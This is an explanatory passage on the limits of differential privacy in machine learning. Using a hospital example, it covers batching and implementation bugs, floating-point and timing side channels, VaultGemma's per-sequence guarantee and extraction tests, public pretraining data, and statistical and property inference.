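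When a batch is full, removing Maria's scan makes room for one that the software would otherwise have dropped, so the total can change by two gradients instead of one. The formula above therefore counts every oversized batch as a possible failure. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) proposes adding a random number of blank records before applying the cap, so that a blank takes her place instead of another patient's scan. The blanks also hide the true batch sizes, which must stay secret for the proof to hold. In the paper's tests, this raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 71 blanks per batch for the hospital.

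Another option is to assign each scan independently to one random batch in every pass. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that this is about as easy to run as shuffling and, at practical settings, gives privacy similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) found that a related method, in which every record takes part in a fixed number of steps, needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling. A hospital that switches from shuffling to one of these methods may not lose any accuracy, as long as it also uses the matching accountant.

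### Code that adds too little noise

Batch normalisation undermines clipping because it lets one scan affect the gradients of other scans in the batch. An engineer can detect this bug more easily than others, by changing one scan and checking whether the other scans' gradients change.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the public code for a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a privacy guarantee about 30 times better than the best earlier result. Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled one image, drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their attack identified the image as training data for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it, which means that ε was almost certainly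 above 2.79. They calculated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim.

The cause was a mistake about the batch size. The code averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided every image's gradient by 4,096. It then clipped these smaller gradients to a length of C, so one image could still change the total by C. But the code set the noise for a change of only C/4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The same mistake at the hospital would reduce its noise multiplier from 1 to 0.0002.

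Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors. They suggest a simple check that the total gradient of a batch is never longer than the batch size times the most that one record can contribute. The faulty code failed this check. Its developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds bugs by inspecting a program's internal steps. The tool runs the code on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset, but replaces the new noisy results with the recorded ones. Private information should affect the rest of the program only through those results, so the rest should behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, some data have bypassed the noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise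 step across the two runs, and reports an error if they differ by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared.

They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, including these:

- SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from the data, then calculated its result from the original data anyway.
- Diffprivlib built its list of possible classes from the training data. If only one patient had a rare disease, a classifier that listed the disease would reveal that somebody in the data had it.
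- MOSTLY AI's software ran two private calculations on the same column and counted the ε of only one.
- In one configuration, Synthcity added no noise at all.
- Opacus scaled its updates by the exact number of records, which is itself private under the add-or-remove definition. This matters mainly for small datasets. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it was still there.

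Many libraries also mishandled missing values. Software often stores a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is above a limit always returns false. A clipping rule based on that check therefore leaves NaN unchanged, and it can spread into the published result. Only Google's differential privacy library handled such values correctly every time. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in TensorFlow Privacy or JAX Privacy, two other libraries for private training.

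### Rounding and running time

Proofs usually treat noise as an exact real number, but a noise generator can produce only some of the numbers a computer can store. Suppose a generator produced only multiples of 0.3, and an attacker knew that the true count was either 100 or 101. A published count of 100.9 must then come from 100, because 0.9 is a multiple of 0.3 and −0.1 is not. Real generators have much smaller gaps between values, but Mironov showed that a version of this attack works on Laplace noise.

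*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry et al., 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise and tested it on Opacus's implementation of DP-SGD. Given a noisy gradient, the attack identified which of two batches it came from up to 92.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked better at smaller values of ε, because a smaller ε requires more noise and floating-point numbers are spaced further apart at larger values.

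However, the attacker in this test knew every image in both batches and saw the noisy gradient directly, as a central server might in federated learning. Apart from the target, all the images in each batch also had the same label. With ordinary batches of mixed labels, the attack did no better than guessing.

The hospital's clinics get much less information. The final weights combine at least 200 noisy updates, with rounding at every step, so an attacker can't isolate one noise value and test it. Publishing checkpoints from consecutive steps would make isolating a value easier, and the proof that publishing them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee assumes ideal noise.

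One repair is to draw noise from a *discrete Gaussian*, whose values lie on an evenly spaced grid. Jin and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained this way was as accurate as before if the grid was fine enough. According to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026), the privacy proofs for ordinary Gaussian noise don't automatically apply to the discrete version. The paper proposes a different discrete method to which they do apply, so curators can keep using existing accountants.

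The time it takes to generate discrete noise can also reveal the noise's size. Some generators in effect toss a coin until it lands heads and use the number of tosses to set the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer. Jin and colleagues timed a program that published a noisy total and used the timing to infer which of two neighbouring datasets it had processed. They were right 69% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at higher values of ε. Making every calculation take the same time prevents this, and in their test it increased the running time by 10.5%.

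Timing attacks probably work less well on DP-SGD, because each step draws noise for every weight and the total time reveals little about any one draw. Clinics that download a finished model also can't time its training. The risk is greater for a curator who answers live queries or trains on a cloud machine that an attacker shares.

### Filters around a private model

Even if DP-SGD runs perfectly, its privacy proof covers only the steps from receiving the data to producing the weights. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows how other parts of a system can break the guarantee.

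An honest curator can weaken the privacy guarantee by removing near-duplicates before training. Models are less likely to memorise text or images that they see only once, but one record can change which others the filter keeps. In one example, two datasets that differed in one record differed in 256 after the filter. For 256 records, group privacy turns the hospital's one-pass ε of 0.59 into about 151, which is too large to give any protection.

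A *memorisation filter* blocks any output that matches the training data. Suppose the hospital offers an online tool that drafts medical reports, with a filter that stops it from repeating sentences in patients' files. An attacker could ask the tool to repeat a distinctive sentence that they believe is in Maria's file. If the filter blocks it, the sentence is in the data. Her record alone can change the probability that the tool repeats the sentence from 1 to 0, so the system can't satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1. The post-processing guarantee doesn't apply, because the filter checks outputs against the patients' files every time somebody uses the tool.

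The general fix is to make each filter differentially private and add its privacy loss to that of training. The hospital may find it easier to reject scans by a fixed rule applied to each one separately, and to leave out the memorisation filter, since private training already limits how much the model can memorise about one record.

### Evidence for a stated ε

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-226, covers problems like these. It arranges the things an evaluator should check as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The actual protection depends on the levels below, which include the algorithm, its implementation, the assumptions about whom to trust, and the security of the data. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into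 practice.

NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. It also notes that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. An evaluator at the hospital should therefore ask not only what ε was, but also how the software drew the batches, which version of the library it used, and what happened to the data before training.

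The hospital could publish its code so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues note that their analysis would have been much harder without the code. One of the two papers that Annamalai and colleagues examined didn't mention shuffling, and they learned about the shuffling only by reading the code. But open code helps only if someone reads it and someone fixes the mistakes, as the unpatched problem in Opacus shows. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the hospital ran it on the data it described.

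Audits of the trained models can refute a stated ε but not confirm it, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. In the tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the weakest attacker detected no violation in shuffled training, and only the strongest could detect that the software had formed batches before shuffling them. Audits can also require many models. In one test at a stated ε of 1, attacks revealed a violation with 10,000 models but not with 1,000.

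Cebere and colleagues' tool needs little enough computation to run after every code change, and it shows which step failed. It checks only the datasets and code paths that the engineers try, and it can miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. The engineers also have to mark which values should stay the same, and may overlook one. Because both runs use the same random choices, the tool would probably not detect that the software shuffles the data when the privacy accounting is based on Poisson sampling.

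Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of bugs for every possible dataset. Cebere and colleagues report that developers rarely use such proofs for differential privacy, because they would have to rewrite their programs in unfamiliar languages. A more practical option is to build the program from parts that experts have checked, using a library such as OpenDP or Tumult Analytics that tracks sensitivity automatically.

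Even a complete proof covers only the process it describes. A proof that assumes exact real numbers and Poisson sampling does not cover a program that rounds its noise or shuffles its data. It also doesn't account for duplicates that another team at the hospital removed before the training program received the scans.

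## The view that protecting single records is not what people expect

Suppose a phone company trains a language model on its customers' messages. Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob later mentions it to Charlie. If the company deleted everything Alice wrote, Bob's message to Charlie would still reveal the divorce. A differential privacy (DP) guarantee for Alice's messages protects her only about as well as deleting them would. Brown, Lee and colleagues use this example in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) to argue that DP on text falls short of what people mean by privacy, even if the proof is correct and the curator is honest.

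### Secrets that cross records

The privacy guarantee weakens as more people share a secret, even if the secret stays just as sensitive. If the company trains with ε = 2 for everything one customer writes, and Alice, Bob and Charlie all write about the divorce, hiding it means hiding three people's messages. Group privacy then raises ε to 6, and the factor e^ε goes from about 7 to about 400. Brown and colleagues also give the case of the Panama Papers, leaked files about shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing. For 300 people, ε would be 600, which gives no meaningful guarantee, although a leak from those messages could have exposed a source.

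Some secrets also belong to people who contributed no data. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number so that she could get insurance. She didn't work there, so she had no record of her own. A guarantee for everything the husband wrote covers her number, because DP protects the whole content of a record, whoever it concerns. That guarantee isn't enough if the colleague's reply quotes the number, because the reply is part of the colleague's record.

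Text also has no natural unit to protect. Researchers have applied DP to single words, sentences, documents and everything one user wrote. Hiding one sentence may protect a password, but it does little to hide a person's religion if hundreds of emails mention it.

The last part of the argument is that privacy depends on context. Somebody who texts a crisis helpline expects the counsellor to read the message, and perhaps to call an ambulance. They don't expect the helpline to share it with a company that wants to train customer-service software, as one prominent helpline admitted doing. Brown and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, in which the acceptability of sharing information depends on its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. DP can limit what the customer-service model reveals about any one message,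 but it doesn't address whether the company should have had the messages.

Brown and colleagues accept that training with DP is better for users than training without it, and that it suits data such as search histories, where a person's secrets stay in their own record. They would prefer a guarantee for each secret instead of each record, but the curator would then have to know where every secret begins and ends, and one attraction of DP is that it doesn't require this. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public, and adapt them to private text only on the user's own device.

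This objection is much stronger for messages than for the hospital's scans. A chest scan shows one patient, and the hospital knows which one. The objection would apply to a model trained on doctors' notes, because the notes on Maria's sister might list Maria's cancer under family history. A guarantee for each patient would cover Maria's own file but not that line in her sister's.

### Guarantees for a whole person

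Defenders of DP reply that curators should choose a better privacy unit. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) notes that most research still protects individual examples. The Enron emails show how uneven that protection can be. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained on 240,173 of them in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The median sender had written two emails and the busiest 5,049. With ε = 1 for each email, group privacy gives the median sender ε = 2 and the busiest ε = 5,049.

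They tested the same two remedies that the hospital could use for patients with many scans. One caps the number of emails per sender at k and adds enough noise to hide all k. The other samples senders instead of emails and clips the average gradient over several emails from each sampled sender.

The table shows perplexities for GPT-2 fine-tuned with the capping method. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

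| Guarantee for each sender | Up to 2 emails each | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| ε = 3 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| ε = 8 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| No DP | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Using more emails per sender gives the model more to learn from but also requires more noise. At ε = 1, going from five emails per sender to ten made the model worse. DP reduced performance substantially at every setting, though the size of the loss depends on the data. On book summaries, with a whole book as the unit of privacy, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without DP to 27.3 at ε = 1.

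Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) studied the same choice between sampling examples and sampling users in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. They worked out exactly how much privacy each user gets when individual examples are sampled, which allows a fair comparison between the two methods. With the same amount of computation for both, sampling users gave much better models when the privacy guarantee had to be strong or when a large amount of computation was available. It also did better when each user's examples were varied.

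These methods assume that every example belongs to one person, but an email from Alice to Bob may contain Bob's secrets as well as hers. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) therefore attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients. Bob's guarantee then covers every email he sent or received. Someone with the model would learn almost the same thing if the curator had replaced the text of all those emails before training.

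Each email now counts toward the cap of everybody on it, so the curator has to pick a set of emails in which nobody appears more than k times. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple method worked almost as well in practice. It goes through the emails starting with those that involve the fewest people, and keeps each one unless somebody on it has already reached the cap.

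Ganesh and colleagues tried this on the abstracts of 1.7 million research papers, treating the authors as the people to protect. With a cap of two papers per author, the method kept 370,019 abstracts, or 22% of them. The best possible selection was only about 1% larger. A cap of three kept 28%. The method also favours papers with few authors, which were less useful for training. A model trained on the selection was worse than one trained with the same noise on a random set of equal size, by at least as much as the effect of dividing ε by √2.

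Brown and colleagues had anticipated this guarantee, which answers only part of their objection. It covers what Alice and Bob wrote to each other but not what Bob told Charlie. It also protects only the text of the emails, so the curator has to keep the record of who wrote to whom confidential. And it requires a list of the people on each message, which an email provider has but a company scraping the web usually doesn't.

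Other proposals are meant to protect the secret itself. *Selective* DP protects only the sensitive parts of a text, but according to *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), the curator must know which parts those are. Removing duplicates helps with text that people have copied word for word, provided the filter doesn't weaken the guarantee. Deduplication wouldn't have helped the journalists much, since they discussed the same secret in different words.

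### What seven copies do to VaultGemma's guarantee

VaultGemma is a good test of this dispute because its published guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10, covers one 1,024-token sequence rather than one document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled documents from better sources more often, and a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources. The *VaultGemma* technical report states that repeated sequences count as separate units.

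For a passage that fits within one sequence and appears seven times, the group-privacy formula gives ε = 7 × 2 = 14 and

δ = 7 × e^14 × 1.1 × 10^-10 ≈ 9 × 10^-4.

A tighter version of the formula, which Chua and colleagues cite, replaces 7 × e^14 with (e^14 − 1)/(e^2 − 1) and lowers δ to about 2 × 10^-5. But ε is still 14, so e^ε is about 1.2 million. An attacker who started with even odds could become 99.9999% sure that the passage was in the training data, so the theorem no longer guarantees useful protection against membership inference.

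It can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. The table applies the earlier limit on recovering a secret, e^ε · baseline + δ, to a random ten-digit number, using the tighter δ.

| Sequences that contain the number | ε | δ | Highest chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10^-10 | 1 in 160 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10^-5 | 1 in 7,100 |
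| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 5.7% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | No limit |

With seven copies, the number is still fairly safe. But phone numbers aren't random, and an attacker who knew the first three digits would have only seven left to guess, which would raise the limit on their chance of guessing correctly to 12%.

The calculation also assumes that all seven copies come from one document and that nobody else repeated the number. A medical history of 5,000 tokens would fill about five sequences, so seven copies would fill about 35, and this formula gives no privacy guarantee for a group of that size. Researchers have proved tighter group bounds specifically for DP-SGD, so the real limits are probably somewhat better than those in the table.

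Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* clearly explains that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. The announcement adds that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever the data can be matched to users. The model card, which many developers will read instead, gives the same ε and δ for "individual examples" without specifying that an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A reader could easily take "example" to mean a document or a person.

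### Two tests of what VaultGemma memorised

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data, spread evenly across the sources. For each sample, it gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. It counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. Google detected no memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without DP, had a detectable rate on the same kind of test, so the test can find memorisation when there is enough of it. If Google found exactly zero cases, the rate for text sampled this way is very likely below three in a million.

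In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran nearly the same test on text chosen to be easier to extract. They used 14,460 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there.

| Model | Trained with DP? | Exact matches | Within 10% |
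|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's exact-match rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. In one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of apparently random characters, when given the first half.

Both results can be right, because most text in a large collection isn't like the passages that Diwan and colleagues chose. Those passages came from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a benchmark whose organisers picked only text that a model could already reproduce exactly from some prompt. They described the examples as "somewhat easy-to-extract". Even if VaultGemma also reproduced 7.6% of such passages in Google's test, Google would probably have found none if fewer than about 40 of the million samples were passages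 of this kind. It seems plausible that they were that rare, since Google had filtered the data to reduce this kind of copying, but only Google can check.

The second test doesn't show that VaultGemma's guarantee is false either. Suppose each of the 14,460 passages had appeared in at most seven training sequences, and a model trained without them would have had practically no chance of producing them. The group bound would then allow an average of about 0.3 exact matches in total, but VaultGemma produced about 1,100. Unless something went wrong with the training, nearly all the passages it reproduced must therefore have appeared in more than seven sequences or been predictable from other text. Both could easily be true of a standard software licence. Diwan and colleagues agree that Google's result is consistent with a guarantee for each record. They object that Google's test mostly missed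 the text a model is most likely to memorise.

Their own study has important limits. They had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check how often, if at all, each passage appeared in it. They report that VaultGemma memorised about 30% less than comparable models, but DP may not account for all of that difference. Gemma 2 2B followed a similar recipe but is twice as large, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size, but its developers used a different recipe. VaultGemma is also weaker in general, and a weaker model will complete fewer passages of any kind.

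Diwan and colleagues also tried to get personal information out of VaultGemma with 200 short prompts, such as a request for the phone number of someone called Sarah. Two of the answers matched real people. One gave an employee's full name, employer and the employer's web address. They acknowledge that this isn't proof of memorisation, because they couldn't search the training data, and a model that combines common names with real organisations will sometimes describe a real person by accident. They built the prompts from six templates and ten first names, so at most 60 were different, and they always took the model's most likely answer, so repeating a prompt gave the same result. Running the same prompts on a model whose training data are public would show how often such matches happen by chance.

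Both the proof and Google's test are reassuring for somebody whose phone number appears once on an obscure page, but much less so for somebody whose number appears on dozens of pages, perhaps because other people posted it to harass them.

### Public data underneath a private model

Most developers of private models, like the hospital, take a model trained without DP on public data and fine-tune it with DP on the sensitive data, rather than training from scratch as VaultGemma's developers did. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a large code-completion model and private code.

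The main reason to pretrain on public data before fine-tuning with DP is accuracy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that several groups have fine-tuned language models this way with only modest losses. For images, the gain can be large. On ImageNet, the best model trained with DP from scratch reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while one that started from four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) give both figures in *Position*, but they object to calling such models private.

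The main example is a real person, Peter W., who put his phone number next to technical documents in a report to the government. The report ended up online and then in the training data of GPT-2, which can reproduce the number along with his email and postal addresses. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the resulting model as privacy-preserving. Peter types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, but that is unlikely to satisfy him.

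Peter had published his number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about politics, whose writers probably didn't know anyone had recorded them. Tramèr and colleagues also mention a report that a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and that a coding assistant later gave it to another user, who took the money.

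One reply is that the harm happened when the information went online, since anyone could already find it. Tramèr and colleagues compare a model's use of such information to *doxing*, where somebody collects scattered personal details and posts them together. Doxing does harm even if each detail was already public, and a model can likewise spread information far beyond where it first appeared. The added harm is probably small for a number that a search engine finds in seconds, but it is larger for a page that the owner has since deleted, because the model may still reproduce it.

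Defenders could also explain more clearly that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues doubt this would work. Many people already struggle to understand DP when it covers all the data, and they often can't know which of their information is on the web. If a model sold as private leaks somebody's address, people may also lose trust in uses of DP that do cover all the data, such as a census.

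A more practical reply is to choose the public data more carefully, by using curated sources such as Wikipedia or asking people for permission. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote, most of the benefit of pretraining seemed to come from huge collections that nobody had checked, and they left open whether cleaner data would work as well. The hospital has an easier choice than a company building a chatbot, since it only needs a network that recognises shapes and textures. But even ImageNet, a standard choice, contains nudity and pictures of children.

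Tramèr and colleagues also question whether public data help as much as the benchmarks suggest. A common test is to pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, but all ten of CIFAR-10's categories are in ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the web, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which amounts to ε = 0. Medical images are less common online, and BASIC-L, another model trained on web data, scored only 59.6% on a medical image test where random guessing would get about half right.

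Later results are more encouraging for the hospital. Models pretrained on large public image collections and then fine-tuned with DP on two sets of chest X-rays came close to the best accuracy without DP. The researchers didn't train a model from scratch with DP for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the public images helped.

The remaining option is to pretrain with DP as well. Like Tramèr and colleagues, the VaultGemma technical report warns that using DP only for fine-tuning can create a "false sense of security", because fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model has already memorised. But pretraining with DP still greatly reduces performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similarly sized model trained without DP. Google puts VaultGemma's overall performance at about the level of ordinary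 models from five years earlier.

Pretraining with DP also doesn't solve the problem of what unit the guarantee protects. The model card recommends VaultGemma for fine-tuning on health or financial data where the base model must not "carry risks from public pre-training data". This overstates the protection, given how many repeated passages the model reproduced. If the hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma on its doctors' notes, with each patient as the unit, it would have to report a fine-tuning guarantee that covers everything in a patient's file and a separate pretraining guarantee that covers 1,024 tokens of a web page.

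## Inferences and attacks that the guarantee does not address

Suppose the hospital's staff are honest, its code is correct, and each patient counts as one record. An insurer could still use the published model to raise somebody's premiums, and a rival could still learn what kind of patients the hospital treats. Neither would break the guarantee, which limits only how much the model depends on any one patient's data.

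### What a study reveals about people outside it

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes a smoker called Mary who takes part in a study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise, as they would have if she hadn't taken part. DP aims to limit harm to this kind, which comes from a study's conclusions. Those conclusions can also help Mary, for example by persuading her to quit.

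The same thing can happen with a model. Suppose the hospital has records on 20,000 ex-smokers over 60 with a chronic cough, and 6,000 of them have a certain lung disease. The simplest model it could publish is a table of such counts. If it uses ε = 0.5 for each count, for a total of 1, the noise changes each by about 2, so it might publish 19,998 and 6,002. Tom is 64, used to smoke, has a chronic cough and has never been to the hospital. An insurer who knows this and had assumed his risk was the general population's 3% would now put it at 30%.

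The insurer's estimate has risen tenfold, although e^1 is only about 2.7. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Tom's own record would have made almost no difference. If he had been a patient with the disease, the true share would have been 30.003% instead of 30%. A smaller ε would hardly help him. At a total ε of 0.01, the noise would change each count by about 200, leaving the insurer's estimate at roughly 29% to 31%. A neural network trained with DP-SGD can learn the same pattern from gradients instead of counts.

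In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) used survey data from 30,718 adults to build a classifier from noisy counts. The classifier guessed a person's marital status or occupation from attributes such as education and working hours. For roughly a quarter of the people, its guess of marital status had a confidence above 80%. Across the tests, guesses with that much confidence were right up to 85% of the time. The classifier did about as well on people whose data Cormode had held back as on those whose data was used to build it.

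### Whether this is a privacy violation

Dwork and Roth argue that a release does not violate a person's privacy merely because it changes what an attacker believes about that person. If privacy were defined by comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after a release, any useful release would count as a violation. For example, if an attacker wrongly believed that everyone had two left feet, a database showing otherwise would change the attacker's beliefs about everybody. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to before-and-after comparisons, which would treat even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach.

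The use of DP in the 2020 US census led to a dispute over whether statistical inference violates privacy. Kenny and colleagues used census statistics to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with the DP data as with the 2010 census data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that to call such a prediction a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that Kenny and colleagues had confused a pattern in the population with a fact about a person. If a voter moves across the country, for example, the prediction can change, though the voter's ethnicity doesn't.

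Cormode disagrees, using the statistician Tore Dalenius's definition that a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets somebody determine a person's data more accurately than before. An attacker who becomes confident of Tom's diagnosis doesn't care whether Tom took part in the study. The attacker couldn't have afforded to run a study costing millions, but the published results provide the classifier for free.

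Dwork showed that no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard against every attacker. In one example, the attacker knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, so a survey of Lithuanian heights reveals hers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) object in *Inferential or Differential* that the proof concerns an idealised attacker and has unclear practical importance. They propose protecting people against some statistical inferences directly. Cormode accepts that the example sounds absurd, but points out that an attacker needs only the much more ordinary assumption that a person's secret is related to their age, sex and other visible traits in the usual way.

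Researchers also disagree about how much a model helps such an attacker. *Imputation* fills in a missing attribute from correlations in similar data, without using the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), most attacks that queried a model were no more accurate than imputation. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) replies that an outsider rarely has data that closely match the private training set. For the most vulnerable groups, imputation with less suitable data did worse than attacks on the model. This supports Cormode's point that a release can give attackers knowledge of the population that they would otherwise lack.

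If people's data are independent of one another, ε also limits what a release can reveal about one person's data. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) explains that this fails when the data are correlated, because other people's records then contain information about that person too. Genomes are one example. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) notes that a person's genome contains information about close family members.

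The two sides mostly agree about what an attacker can learn but disagree about what to compare it with. DP compares a study that includes a person's data with the same study without it, which is the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to take part. But as Kifer and colleagues acknowledge, a person might strongly prefer that nobody had done the study. Their example is Facebook "Likes", which correlate with sexual orientation and religious views. A DP analysis could find those correlations, and anyone could then apply them to a user whose Likes are public. The user may feel wronged if they didn't know what their Likes revealed.

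Adding enough noise to protect Tom would also make the model useless to doctors. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) warns that banning all such inferences would prevent most scientific discovery, and suggests combining DP with rules on how organisations may use data. A law against using these inferences to set premiums would protect Tom more than reducing ε would.

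### Facts about the whole training set

In *property inference*, also called distribution inference, the attacker wants to learn something about the training data as a whole. A rival might want to know what share of a hospital's patients are on low incomes. A hospital that treats many people with HIV might want to keep the share of its patients who have HIV confidential to protect them from stigma.

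Record-level DP doesn't hide a group's share of the records, such as the share of women, because changing it noticeably takes many records. To go from 50% women to 49% among a million patients, the hospital would have to replace 10,000 women with men. That takes 20,000 additions and removals, so under group privacy the hospital's one-pass ε of 0.59 grows to 11,800. Adding enough noise to hide that difference would also hide almost everything else the model is supposed to learn.

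Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* with models that predict income from US census records. In each test, the attacker had to tell whether the share of women in the training data was 50% or one other value. The other values ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The attacker trained 50 shadow models for each of the two shares and checked which group's predictions were more like the target model's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

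| Training of the target model | Average accuracy of the attack | Number of random records that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 82.5% | 4.2 |
| ε = 1.0 | 86.4% | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.12 | 91.5% | 4.8 |

In the two DP rows, the attacker trained the shadow models with the same ε as the target, which is realistic because curators usually publish ε. When the attacker trained the shadow models without DP, the attack was less accurate but still worked well for shares far from 50%. Suri and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy partly to the mismatch between the non-DP shadow models and the DP target.

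The experiment doesn't show that more noise increases the leak, because each test was repeated only five times and the last column shows no steady trend. According to that column, the attacker learned about as much as from checking the sex of three to five people drawn at random from the training distribution. The leak was larger for models trained without DP on hand X-rays, which are closer to the hospital's scans. There, the attack on the share of women was as informative as about 12 random records.

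Language models can reveal proportions in their training data more directly. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models without DP on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors. They prompted each model with openings such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 continuations per prompt, and counted how many of the imaginary patients were women. For Llama 3, the estimated share of women was off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average.

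The attack worked when the model was trained to write both sides of the conversation. When it was trained to write only the doctors' replies, the average error grew to between 6 and 24 points, because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. DP might make the estimate less accurate by making the model worse, but a model that imitates its training conversations well will tend to reproduce their proportions too.

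A curator who knows which property to hide can do so directly. Suri and colleagues removed records until the two groups were the same size, which cut the attack's accuracy on the census data to below 57% but left the model less data to learn from. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) instead adds noise designed for the chosen property, which gives much more useful results than group privacy would. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses further training to shift the outputs of an already trained language model towards a chosen ratio, without needing the original data. None of these methods can hide every property at once, because a model that revealed nothing about its training data would be useless.

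### Data supplied after training

The training guarantee doesn't cover data that people give the model later. If a clinic uses an online version of the diagnosis tool, whoever runs the server can see every scan the clinic uploads. A clinic that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers avoids this, but it still has to protect the scans it stores.

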